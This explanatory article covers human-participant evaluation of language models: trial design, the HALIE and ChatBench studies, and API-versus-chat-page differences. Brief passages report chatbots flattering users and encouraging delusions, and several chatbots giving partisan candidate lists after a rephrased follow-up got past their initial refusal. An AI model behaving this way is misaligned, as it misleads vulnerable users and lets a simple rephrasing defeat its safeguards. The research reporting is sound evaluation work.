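# Evaluating language models with people: how methods from human-computer interaction are used to assess AI systems

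## What it means to test a language model with people

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. Companies, governments and academics test these models to find out what they can do and what damage they might cause. In most tests, a script sends the model a fixed set of questions. In a smaller number of studies, people use the model while researchers measure what those people get done, decide, believe or feel. The methods for these studies come largely from human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, and from the older experimental traditions of psychology, medicine and economics.

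Suppose a school physics test includes the question "How much current does a 2,300-watt heater draw on a 230-volt supply?" A test script sends the model this exact question with four possible answers, the model picks 10 amps, and the script marks it correct. Now suppose a person who read the question an hour ago asks the model "how many amps does a 2300 watt heater use", leaving out the voltage. If the model assumes an American 120-volt socket, it will answer about 19 amps, which is correct for that voltage but not for the original question. A model that asks for the voltage does better if the person knows it. A model might also give a table for several countries, and the person might copy the wrong row. In all these cases the model's physics is correct, but the person may still end up with the wrong answer.

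A static benchmark gives a model a fixed set of questions and scores its responses against known answers, with no person taking part. An interactive evaluation examines exchanges between a user and a system, and how those exchanges affect the result or the user. HALIE, a framework from 2022, was an early attempt to record and score such exchanges. A system here means the model, which produces the text, plus the interface, instructions and tools through which people use it.

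To find out where a result comes from, researchers compare up to three conditions on the same task: the model by itself (AI-alone), the person without it (user-alone), and the two together (user-AI). Suppose the model alone gets 90 of 100 heater questions right, people alone get 50, and people with the model get 65. People gain 15 points from using the model, which is less than half of its 40-point lead over them. Researchers need the user-alone score to know whether the model helped and the AI-alone score to know how much help was available.

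In the technical literature, a test can be called "interactive" even if no human user takes part. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, surveyed 14,767 papers that introduced or updated a test for language models. Wang counts a design as interactive when the feedback depends on what the system does, for example when a coding system builds a web page, receives a report on how the page behaves in a browser, and tries again. The share of papers with an interactive design rose from 9.5% in the first eight months of 2024 to 28.2% in the same months of 2026. About 95% of papers used fixed sets of tasks throughout, and the share in which people scored the answers directly fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. A language model labelled the papers, so these figures are approximate, but they are not evidence of rapid growth in testing models with people.

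### The methods HCI lends

The most controlled method is the laboratory task study. Every participant gets the same task, interface and time limit, and the researcher records each step. This makes it easy to see where things go wrong, but the setting is artificial, and researchers can easily forget that mistakes there have no real consequences. Short sessions also miss effects that take weeks to develop. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments of this kind, gives the example of a one-hour coding study, which cannot show whether workers pick up lasting skills or come to depend on the tool.

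A field experiment compares people who are given the tool with people who are not, as they do tasks they would have done anyway in their own jobs or homes. This makes the comparison more realistic but harder to control, because colleagues share tips and the product may change halfway through.

To study changes that happen slowly, such as forming a habit or an attachment, researchers need a longitudinal study, which measures the same people repeatedly over weeks or months. In a diary study, participants write down what they did and how they felt as the study goes on. People drop out of long studies, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. In diaries, participants record only what they noticed and took the trouble to write down.

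Log analysis studies records of conversations that took place without a researcher present. Logs can include millions of conversations, enough to capture rare events. But a log shows only what the woman typed about her heater, not what she then plugged in. It also covers only people who chose to use the product, and it rarely establishes whether the system caused what happened next.

None of this explains why she left out the voltage. Perhaps she did not know that it mattered. An interview might reveal the reason, as might a think-aloud session, in which the participant says what she is thinking while she works. Such sessions are good at turning up explanations that the researcher had not thought of, but they are a poor guide to how common those explanations are, because the samples are small and talking while working can change the work.

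Questionnaires are the easiest way to find out what people feel, but their results can be hard to interpret. The best-known example in HCI is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which came out of aerospace research in the 1970s and 1980s. After a task, participants rate its mental, physical and time demands, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. Researchers often merge the ratings into one workload score, and *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) repeats a warning that the merged score can hide which factor changed. More seriously, it is unclear what the score means. In *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025) report more than 19,000 citations of the index and point to an earlier review that found 68 different definitions of mental workload. They tested the index against a second workload questionnaire on a typical HCI task and found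 little evidence that the two agreed, or that either picked up the differences HCI researchers care about. So when people who use a chatbot report a lighter load, researchers can't safely infer anything beyond the report itself, since those people may have understood the problem faster or just copied the answer.

### From a question to a trial

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot helps people answer household electricity questions. She could compare people who already use chatbots with people who don't, but the users may be younger or better with numbers. Such differences can cause a selection effect, a bias that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out or from those in the comparison group. A randomized controlled trial ("trial" for short) addresses differences between the groups by randomly assigning who gets the chatbot. On average, this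 spreads the differences between people evenly across the groups, including differences nobody thought to measure. If the chatbot group then does better by more than luck would explain, the chatbot is the likely reason.

The other group works under the control condition, and the choice of control can determine the result. A chatbot may look very useful compared with working unaided but add nothing compared with a search engine. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of this kind or were running one. Some had given their control group basic web search, while others had provided human experts or different software. The interviewees also worried about contamination, which happens when people in the control group quietly use a chatbot anyway. One contrasted this with a drug trial, where control patients would struggle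 to get the drug. Blinding, the medical practice of keeping patients from knowing which treatment they have, mostly fails because people can see that they are talking to an AI, and their expectations of it affect the result.

Some people who are given the chatbot hardly use it. Trials usually compare the groups as they were randomly assigned, regardless of who used the chatbot. This estimates the effect of offering the chatbot, which can be much smaller than its effect on the people who use it.

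In a between-subjects design, each person works under one condition. In a within-subjects design, each person works under both and serves as her own comparison. Differences in ability between people then largely cancel out, so the study needs fewer participants. However, the effects of the first condition can carry over into the second. If she learns from the chatbot in the first half that current is watts divided by volts, she still knows it in the second half, when she works without the chatbot. Researchers vary the order and swap the questions to limit this, but they cannot restore a participant's earlier beliefs. When people do many separate tasks, researchers can also randomly assign the tasks, instead of the people, to conditions.

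Before a study starts, the researcher should preregister it by filing a dated record of her analysis plan and her primary outcome, the one measurement that will answer the study's question. Otherwise, she could measure many outcomes and pick a significant one afterwards. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If a chatbot has no effect and the researcher measures 12 unrelated outcomes, the probability that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about what AI does to people.

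Size matters as much as significance, and for that researchers report a confidence interval. Say that 100 people with the chatbot and 100 without it each answer one question, and that 60 and 50 of them get it right. The difference is 10 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval is

10 ± 1.96 × 100 × √(0.6 × 0.4/100 + 0.5 × 0.5/100),

which runs from about −4 to +24 points. If many researchers repeated the study and each worked out an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. An interval this wide is compatible with a chatbot that does slight harm and with one that helps enormously. A report of "no significant effect" from this study would be correct, and a reader who took it to mean "no effect" would be badly wrong. With 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval shrinks to roughly 6 to 14 points.

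Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure, and good statistics cannot make up for a lack of it. The share of correct answers shows whether people ended up with the right number, but it is a poor measure of whether they understand electricity, because someone who copies "10 amps" scores the same as someone who works it out. Ecological validity is how closely the test situation resembles real use, and increasing it tends to reduce researchers' control. Paskov and colleagues explain that longer, more natural studies give people more chances to share tips or break the rules, while short, tightly run studies protect the comparison but resemble real use less.

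### Harms that no single reply contains

In 2025 Lujain Ibrahim of the University of Oxford and four co-authors, two of them from Anthropic and OpenAI, applied this kind of thinking to safety tests. They focused on interaction harm, which arises from exchanges with a system, often over time, rather than from any single output. They imagine a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a standard safety check, but the student comes to rely on the companion for decisions and comfort.

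Ibrahim and colleagues find three faults in current practice. First, most safety tests are static. They score one reply to one prompt, so they miss small biases that add up over many hiring decisions and behaviour that appears only several turns into a conversation. Second, the tests use prompts from researchers or paid online workers to represent all users, although there is evidence that models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who seems to be asking, and that they produce more toxic replies to African American English than to Standard American English. Third, the tests lack construct validity. For example, a test can show that a reply contains manipulative language without showing that the reply manipulated anyone.

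That last objection is the hardest to meet with a better benchmark. Longer scripted conversations partly answer the complaint about single replies, and wider recruitment helps with the one about the universal user. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports 119,890 judgments of 28 models by 23,404 participants, with recruitment stratified by demographic group. But these participants judged which models they preferred, and people may well prefer a reply that misleads them. If the harm is a change in someone's beliefs or habits, researchers have to measure that change.

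The remedy Ibrahim and colleagues propose has three principles, and the first concerns the scenario. Designers should begin with what the user is after and who might get hurt: a user may set out to harm others, come to harm herself, or harm others without meaning to, as when she trusts a biased assessment of a job applicant. They should also settle how she works with the model, for which the authors list five modes:

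- Collaborative: the person and the model write and revise the same report together.
- Directive: the person hands over a whole task, such as drafting a marketing campaign.
- Assistive: the person writes and stays in charge, and the model suggests edits.
- Cooperative: each makes a separate part, say the model the charts and the person the analysis.
- Explorative: the person chats or brainstorms with no set task.

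The same model can pose different risks depending on how people use it. Someone who hands over a whole task sees little of how the model did it, so the obvious risk is that they miss errors. For someone who chats idly with the model for months, the more likely risk is becoming attached to it.

The second principle is to measure impact along a stated causal chain, from a property of the model, through its behaviour, to an effect on the person. The effect may be psychological (a belief or a mood), behavioural (whether the person follows the advice and donates money), or a change in the quality of the person's work. The third principle concerns how people are represented in the test. Researchers can use live participants, chat logs or simulated users, but the last two are substitutes with their own problems. On this view, a test in which people rate isolated replies is still static. A conversation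 with a realistic simulated user can count as interactive if researchers have checked the results against effects on real people.

This argument is about what tests could detect, and it does not establish how much harm existing tests have missed. The authors acknowledge that controlled studies of individuals would also miss changes in institutions and professions. They still see a use for benchmarks, because once an experiment has linked a pattern in a model's replies to a measured effect on people, a script can easily check for that pattern.

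### The case for benchmarks

Static tests are cheap and quick to run, which matters a lot when new models arrive every few weeks. A laboratory can run the same questions on each new model, and a rival can check the score. Nobody has to recruit participants or expose them to anything harmful. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) proposes an alternative to static tests but acknowledges that their main advantage is letting anyone compare models under the same conditions, with a fixed input and a single reference answer.

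Trials with people are hard to repeat or extend to another model. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed described reviewers asking why a study had not tried some other model, even though that would have required finding a whole new group of people. Another pointed out that even a faithful repeat six months later would not be a clean comparison, because people in general would have had more practice with chatbots by then.

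METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published an account of a laboratory biology trial by one of the people who ran it. Four new leading models came out during the trial. By this account, companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of building two well-known biology benchmarks, $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can rerun benchmarks on the next model for very little money, but benchmarks become less useful over time. Test questions leak into training data, so a model can score well on material it has already seen. Once models beat human experts on a benchmark, which now tends to happen within months, a developer can no longer cite a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

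The author suggests continuing to run benchmarks on every model and adding in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, to check whether the benchmark scores still track what people can do with the models. A risky model could then be in use for months before a trial reveals the risk. The author accepts this delay only where misuse is unlikely and the company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which it cannot do for a model with freely downloadable weights.

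## A framework for recording and scoring interaction: HALIE, 2022

*Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) proposed a standard way to record and score how people work with language models, called HALIE (Human-AI Language-based Interaction Evaluation). A benchmark records a question, a reply and a score, but a person working with a model may also delete part of a query, ignore a reply and ask again before settling on an answer. The team, almost all of them at Stanford University, wanted to know whether people do best with the model that has the best benchmark score.

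### How a session becomes a trace

HALIE divides every system into a model, an interface, and system logic. The system logic consists of the rules that determine what text the model receives and what the user sees.

The state, written sₜ, is everything the system needs to know at step t. Mostly this is the text in each box on the screen, though it can include hidden material such as earlier conversations. An action, aₜ, is something the user does, such as pressing a key or clicking a button. A transition function takes the current state and the action and works out the next state:

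sₜ₊₁ = Transition(sₜ, aₜ)

For most actions this is trivial. If she types a letter, the letter appears in the box. If she fills in a survey, the system stores her answers. An action that calls on the model sets off three steps:

1. Create the prompt: the system turns the current state into the text that the model will receive.
2. Query the model: it sends that text, along with settings such as how random the reply may be, and gets back one or more completions, the usual name for text that a model produces from a prompt.
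3. Show the completions: it puts some or all of them on the screen, in a reply box, a chat window or a pop-up list.

The cycle repeats until the user finishes. The interaction trace is the resulting list of pairs, (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on. The notation comes from Markov decision processes, a standard way of modelling step-by-step choices. Research on these processes usually looks for the best way to act, but Lee and colleagues only wanted to observe what people do.

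One of their quiz questions asks how many people believed, before President Nixon resigned, that he should be removed from office. The options are 79%, 98%, 33% and 57%. In the short trace for that question below, the first query is an example from Lee and colleagues, and the rest is invented.

| Step | State (on the screen) | Action (by the user) | Transition (by the system) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Question, four options, empty query box | Types "Nixon approval rating after watergate" | Puts the text in the box |
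| 2 | The same, with her query in the box | Clicks "generate" | Sends the model those five words and nothing else, then shows the reply: 24 percent |
| 3 | Question, query and first reply | Types a new query: did 57 percent want Nixon removed? | Replaces the text in the box |
| 4 | Question, new query and first reply | Clicks "generate" | Sends only the new query, then shows the reply: yes |
| 5 | Question, new query and second reply | Selects 57% | Marks the option |
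| 6 | The same, with 57% marked | Clicks "next" | Stores the answer and loads the next question |

A real trace would have a row for every keystroke. A test that scores only the final answer would keep only step 5, where she gets the question right. The other steps give some reason to doubt that she knew the answer or that the model could reliably give it. Her first query asked about approval rather than support for removal, and her second invited the model to agree with her, which it might also have done if she had suggested 79 percent.

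Two systems that use the same model can behave quite differently if they have different rules for creating the prompt, so it would be a mistake to credit or blame the model alone for the result. In the quiz, the system copied whatever the user typed, so the model never saw the answer options unless she typed them in. In a crossword task, players could scroll back through a chat, but the model received only their latest message. If a player followed up with "and the plural?", the model had no record of the word she meant. In a conversation task, the model did receive the earlier turns.

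### Eight ways to score a session

Once researchers have a trace, they have to choose what to measure, and HALIE sorts the choices along three dimensions. The target is either the output, such as the finished summary, or the process that led to it. The perspective is either the user's (first person) or that of a third party, such as a paid rater or a scoring script. The criterion is either quality, such as accuracy, or preference, such as enjoyment. These make eight combinations, and Lee and colleagues found at least one measure for each.

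| Target | Perspective | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Third party | Quality | Share of quiz answers that are correct |
| Output | Third party | Preference | How interesting outside readers find a metaphor |
| Output | First person | Quality | Whether the user thinks a summary matches the document |
| Output | First person | Preference | How satisfied a writer is with her own metaphors |
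| Process | Third party | Quality | Number of queries per quiz question |
| Process | Third party | Preference | Number of queries during a crossword |
| Process | First person | Quality | How helpful the user found the model |
| Process | First person | Preference | Whether she enjoyed the session |

A standard benchmark fills only the first row. It has no user to give a first-person view, and a single question and reply leave hardly any process to examine. It scores only the quality of the reply. Lee and colleagues exclude tests in which people only rate finished replies and tests in which a second model stands in for the user's judgment. They note that the framework would need extending to cover groups of users.

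The number of queries appears twice in the table, with opposite meanings. Someone who makes five queries is probably struggling if the task is a quiz, but may be having fun if it is a crossword. The trace contains the same clicks in both cases, so the researcher has to interpret them, and HALIE doesn't guarantee that the interpretation is correct.

### Four models and five tasks

Lee and colleagues collected 1,015 traces, all in English, from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They compared four models: three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 (TextDavinci, TextBabbage and Davinci) and Jumbo, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage had been instruction-tuned, which means they were trained further to follow requests. Davinci and Jumbo had not, so they tended to continue whatever text they received.

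The tasks were answering quiz questions, solving a crossword, chatting about a social situation, correcting news summaries and writing metaphors. For the quiz, the researchers took 30 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, with six from each of five subjects. Each of 342 workers answered ten of them, five with one of the models and five alone. Workers were told not to use search engines, and they saw a warning if they switched browser tabs.

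| Model | Correct answers with its help | Queries per question | Helpfulness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 1.78 | 4.60 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 2.32 | 3.26 |
| TextBabbage | 52% | 2.57 | 3.84 |
| Davinci | 48% | 2.66 | 3.52 |

TextDavinci did much better than the other three models on every measure. Users' accuracy with those three was too close to rank them, but users rated Jumbo clearly the least helpful of the three.

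On some subjects, the models surprisingly ranked differently alone than with people. On nutrition, TextBabbage scored lowest of the four alone, yet people who used it did as well as those who used TextDavinci and better than those who used the other two models. On US foreign policy, Davinci scored highest alone and Jumbo lowest, but people did better with Jumbo than with Davinci. Foreign policy was also the subject where both TextDavinci and Davinci scored higher alone than with a person. On global facts and the miscellaneous questions, people with a model scored higher than the model alone.

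Lee and colleagues guess that a weak model could make a good assistant because people used the models more to look up relevant facts than to get the answer outright. The traces also show that, over the session, users phrased fewer queries as questions and included the answer options in more of their queries. One Davinci user found that giving the model the start of a sentence about what causes cancer worked better than asking a question, which makes sense for a model that continues text. A benchmark that sends every model the same question word for word doesn't capture this kind of adjustment.

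In the crossword task, 350 workers spent half an hour on one of five puzzles. They rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five, but it significantly raised the share of correct letters on only one. On a *New York Times* puzzle, people with TextDavinci or TextBabbage did worse. TextBabbage came second overall for helpfulness and enjoyment, but its users filled in the fewest correct letters (47%, compared with 63% for TextDavinci users). Lee and colleagues suspect that fluent, confident errors are the cause. For example, TextBabbage generated the false claim that the United States won the 2018 football World Cup.

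The crossword traces also contained toxic replies to innocent clues. When a player asked who leads a parade, TextDavinci replied with a sentence about the Ku Klux Klan. The researchers counted 28 toxic replies across the four models, most of them from Davinci and Jumbo, and noticed that explicit ones often followed very short queries. Many safety tests use prompts written to provoke a model, but these players were only trying to finish a puzzle. The clipped style of crossword clues may have been enough to trigger toxic replies.

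In the chat task, 189 participants rated TextDavinci highest for fluency, for making sense and for seeming to understand people. But when they marked the replies that made them not want to talk to the chatbot again, they left 91% unmarked for both TextDavinci and Davinci. Davinci's one clear advantage was that its replies were more specific to what the person had said (92% against 83%). Given the message "I have a cat" five times, TextDavinci asked for the cat's name every time. Davinci's replies were more varied, though one of them was "This sentence is false." Lee and colleagues suggest that people tolerated Davinci's odd replies because its replies were specific. This is plausible, but they did not test it by varying specificity alone.

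### How far the reversals hold up

The evidence that benchmark rankings mislead is more limited than one might expect from 1,015 traces. Lee and colleagues say the quiz reversals were a minority of cases. Each model, working alone, answered six nutrition questions once each with randomness turned off, so a single question changed its score by almost 17 percentage points. The four models form six pairs, so across five subjects there were 30 chances for a pair to swap places. With scores this coarse, a few swaps could easily be due to chance.

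The crossword result has a similar weakness. The 350 participants were spread over four models and five puzzles, or about 17 people for each combination. With groups that small, the lack of a significant gain on four puzzles is weak evidence that TextDavinci didn't help. The significantly worse result on one puzzle is harder to dismiss. The metaphor task had only 32 workers. Users were most satisfied with TextDavinci, and outside raters preferred the sentences written with Davinci, but none of those differences was significant.

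The summarization results are stronger evidence, even with just 39 workers. Outside raters judged 89% of TextBabbage's summaries to be consistent with the document, against 65% of TextDavinci's. Yet the people who had to correct the summaries changed TextBabbage's the most, by about 16 words per summary, and TextDavinci's the least, by about 12. Both gaps are statistically significant. A good explanation for them is that TextBabbage copied long stretches of the original article. Copied text is bound to agree with its source, so it rates well for consistency, but an editor who wants a proper summary still has to rewrite it.

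The models are also long out of date. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that companies have since trained their models for conversation, and they guess that this has closed part of the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with people. ChatBench, the subject of the next section, uses newer models and a larger version of the question-answering task. HALIE's participants are another limit, since people paid to answer trivia have different reasons to care about the answer than someone who needs it.

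### The model and the product people use

Lee and colleagues built or adapted all the interfaces themselves and kept them the same for all four models. This made the comparison of models fair, but it left open how much the interface matters. That question has become pressing because most researchers test commercial chatbots through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and receive the reply. They don't use the public chat page, which may add hidden instructions, safety filters, web search and on-screen notices.

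Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the API and half through the chat page. A third model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas, and research assistants pasted its messages into the chat page by hand. Two human graders then scored each reply for behaviour such as flattery, pushback and encouraging the delusion. ChatGPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through the API as on the chat page, where it referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the chat page did worse. Testing only through the API would have made ChatGPT-4o look more dangerous than it was on the chat page, and ChatGPT-5 look safer.

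The study had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and the two graders agreed only moderately. In August 2025, the ChatGPT-5 API produced about ten times as much bad behaviour as good on the same 14 opening prompts. By October the proportions had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. So a score may not apply even to the same API a few weeks later.

The differences are smaller for multiple-choice questions. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT's chat page and through the API. Through each, they asked every question three times with web search on and three times with it off, which gave 4,812 responses. They collected all of them within a week to limit the risk of silent updates. On SafetyBench with search off,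 the API was right 88.5% of the time and the chat page 85.9%. Turning search on made both less accurate and put the chat page ahead, 84.4% to 80.6%. On BBQ, the chat page trailed by two or three points with search on or off.

At one point Encarnación and colleagues describe the first SafetyBench gap as chat-page answers being roughly half as likely to be correct. This misreads an odds ratio of 0.53, which compares odds (right answers per wrong answer) rather than probabilities. The difference in the percentage of correct answers was modest. Much of the disagreement between the chat page and the API was ordinary randomness, because each often gave different answers to the same question. On BBQ without search, two chat-page answers disagreed 10% of the time, and a chat-page answer disagreed with an API answer 13% of the time.

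The text people would read differed far more. With search on, only about 4% of all the web pages cited by the API or the chat page were cited by both. Some of that difference may be chance, because repeating a search can bring up different pages. With search off, 39% of the API's SafetyBench replies gave only the chosen option, while the chat page almost always added an explanation. Both kinds of reply get the same accuracy score for the same choice, but the explanation might affect whether a person believes the answer. A study that gave participants the API's bare replies would be testing them on something ChatGPT's users rarely see.

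### A dispute about voting information

This technical question became a public argument in late 2026. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ahead of the US midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could cause someone to miss a deadline or a required step. About one in three of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Asked about voting in a Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

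Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that part of the test used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that a separate internal study had found Claude's API answers comparable to those on the web page.

Both statements could be true. According to Financial Express' *Claude will answer ‘Where do I vote?’ and deliver election results* (2026), the Claude page already showed a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting resource, when users asked about registration or polling places. The banner offers a better source but doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer. On October 14 Anthropic also announced that Claude would start giving official voting information in its answers later that month. That could correct the deadline in later answers, but the nonprofit's October data may include many earlier ones. To settle the matter, someone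 would have to ask the same questions through both routes on the same days and publish the answers.

The objection weakens the ranking of chatbots more than it weakens the finding that Claude's model gets deadlines wrong. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) compares what the companies say they do about voting questions, but doesn't test whether it works. For example, OpenAI has a partnership with Democracy Works, the group behind TurboVote, to supply accurate information, while the measure listed for Anthropic is the banner. If companies put their safeguards in different places, an API test can leave out more of one product than of another.

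A similar argument broke out in 2024, after about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through their APIs and rated around half of the answers inaccurate. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reported that Meta called the findings "meaningless". The company said the tested model, Llama 2, was meant for developers, and that its consumer product mostly sent people to state election authorities when given the same prompts. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), the organisers accepted that an API doesn't always give the same answers as a chat page, but pointed out that other companies' public chatbots ran on Llama 2. Meta's safeguards on its own product didn't protect people using those chatbots.

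None of these election tests included voters. In HALIE's terms, even a test on the real chat page belongs in the first row of the table if an outsider scores one answer for accuracy. Only a test with participants can show whether people notice the banner, click on it and register in time.

A simple follow-up can change the result, though. NPR's reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, and a test that stopped there would have recorded five refusals. When the reporters asked again, saying for instance that they were in a hurry, every chatbot except Google's Gemini produced a list of candidates to match the voter's politics.

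## Turning a benchmark into conversations: ChatBench, 2025

HALIE's quiz gave some evidence that a model's score when answering alone is a poor guide to how well people do with its help, but the quiz had only six questions per subject. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) ran a much larger version in *ChatBench*, using 396 questions from MMLU, the same multiple-choice benchmark. They collected answers from models alone, people alone, and people chatting with a model.

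The questions cover elementary, high-school and college maths, conceptual physics and moral scenarios. One of the easier ones is to find which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not become 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. MMLU contains some faulty questions, and with a wrong answer key, a person's correct answer would be marked wrong. Chang and colleagues therefore kept only questions that had passed an earlier team's review. They also had o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, answer the questions, and checked by hand the ones it got wrong.

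### How the study worked

Chang and colleagues preregistered the main study and recruited 650 participants through Prolific, a website that finds people for paid research. They randomly assigned each person one subject, twelve questions and one of two models, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's smaller and weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Participants saw both models labeled only as "AI Chatbot".

In Phase 1, each person answered three questions alone. In Phase 2, they answered nine more with the chatbot. They had to send it at least one message per question, but nobody told them what to write.

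Phase 2 had two conditions. In the answer-first condition, people tried each question alone before opening the chat, which allows a within-subjects comparison of the same person's answers to the same question before and after the chat. This is less realistic, because someone who has already worked on a problem and committed to an answer may use a chatbot differently from someone who goes straight to it. In the direct-to-AI condition, people had the chatbot from the start. This is probably closer to ordinary use, but it allows only a noisier, between-subjects comparison for any one question. Accuracy differed little between the two conditions. Averaged over the five subject areas, people with GPT-4o got about 75% right in both, and people with Llama did about three percentage points better when they answered first.

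Participants earned $5 plus 10 cents for each correct answer. The bonus was meant to make them care about the answer, as someone with a real question would, but it also gave them a reason to cheat with Google or ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues compared a pilot of 100 people without the bonus with a pilot of 60 people with it. Accuracy was only about three points higher with the bonus, too little to suggest widespread cheating. The researchers also disabled copying and pasting the question, both to make cheating harder and because people with a real question usually haven't already written it down.

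### What the benchmark scores missed

Chang and colleagues tested the models alone in more than one way. In the letter-only method, which many leaderboards use, the model must reply with just A, B, C or D. In the free-text method, the model gets the same question and options but can reply in any form, and GPT-4o extracts the final answer. Each model answered every question 50 times with each method.

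| Subject and model | People alone | Model alone, letter only | Model alone, free text | People with model, direct to AI | People with model, answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths, GPT-4o | 78% | 74% | 99% | 92% | 90% |
| Elementary maths, Llama | 81% | 43% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| High-school maths, GPT-4o | 41% | 49% | 85% | 70% | 73% |
| High-school maths, Llama | 45% | 30% | 64% | 62% | 64% |
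| College maths, GPT-4o | 28% | 44% | 73% | 52% | 52% |
| College maths, Llama | 40% | 30% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Physics, GPT-4o | 55% | 96% | 97% | 84% | 84% |
| Physics, Llama | 46% | 57% | 62% | 67% | 73% |
| Moral scenarios, GPT-4o | 73% | 80% | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Moral scenarios, Llama | 79% | 31% | 49% | 72% | 74% |

The letter-only scores differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 21 percentage points on average. Much of that gap came from the answer format, because a model that can reply with only one letter can't work through a problem in writing. GPT-4o's score on high-school maths rose from 49% to 85% when it could write freely. The free-text scores were a fairer test, but they still differed from the accuracy of people using the model by 10 points on average.

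People using GPT-4o did better in maths and physics than people working alone, but worse than GPT-4o alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises similar findings from older experiments, mostly with simpler AI systems that sort things into categories. In those experiments, adding a person to a stronger AI lowered performance by about half a standard deviation compared with the AI alone. Results with Llama were more mixed. In physics, people using Llama scored higher than both Llama alone and unaided people, though the lead over Llama alone was not statistically significant. On moral scenarios, they did far better than Llama alone but, if anything, slightly worse than unaided people.

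Chang and colleagues also checked whether people using a model were more accurate on the individual questions that the model answered more accurately alone. The correlation was about 0.45, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives 0.2, so the model's own accuracy accounts for about a fifth of the variation between questions in people's accuracy with its help. That accuracy was a weaker predictor of how much people would improve with the chatbot (about 0.26). A formula that combined the scores of the model alone and of people alone did better, at 0.55 to 0.63.

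Some of this is noise, because the main study had only about four answers for each combination of question, model and condition. To measure the effect, Chang and colleagues simulated people who were exactly as likely as the model to get each question right, with the same small numbers of answers. The simulated correlations were between 0.88 and 0.94, so noise alone cannot explain 0.45. But a model often gets a question right nearly every time or hardly ever, so the simulated answers varied little by chance. Real people are less consistent, so the true correlation is probably somewhat higher than 0.45.

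### Choosing between two models

GPT-4o beat Llama by an average of 25 points on free-text scores. When people used the models, its lead shrank to 9 points in the direct-to-AI condition and 5 in the answer-first condition.

Suppose a company is choosing between GPT-4o and Llama for a homework app. Suppose also that GPT-4o costs $10 more per 1,000 questions and that the company would pay up to 10 cents for each extra correct answer. Based on the free-text scores, GPT-4o would give 250 extra correct answers, at 4 cents each, so it seems worth the extra cost. Based on the direct-to-AI results, it would give 90, at 11 cents each, and based on the answer-first results, it would give 50, at 20 cents each. In both of those cases, the company should choose Llama.

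The choice of model also depends on the subject. In elementary maths, GPT-4o scored 11 points higher than the smaller model when each was tested alone, but in the answer-first condition people got 90% right with either model. A company that teaches young children might reasonably prefer a small model that runs on a phone. In physics, people scored 11 to 17 points higher with GPT-4o, which could justify the extra cost.

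However, the people who happened to get Llama also scored about three points higher without AI, averaged over the subjects. Subtracting each group's unaided score gives a gain of about 20 points from GPT-4o and 8 to 12 points from Llama. GPT-4o's advantage is then about 12 points in direct-to-AI and 9 in answer-first. At 12 points, each extra correct answer costs about 8 cents, and the company should buy GPT-4o after all. The gap still shrinks by half or more, but a close decision can depend on which people ended up in which group.

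For a product that sends complete questions to a model and uses the replies with no person involved, the score of the model alone is still the right one to use.

### Where the conversations went off course

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o label each conversation. They counted a conversation as mirroring the benchmark if the person's first real message was a near-exact rephrasing of the question, the model gave an answer, and the person submitted that answer. Only 34% met all three conditions. GPT-4o's labels will contain some mistakes, but probably not so many that the true share is a large majority.

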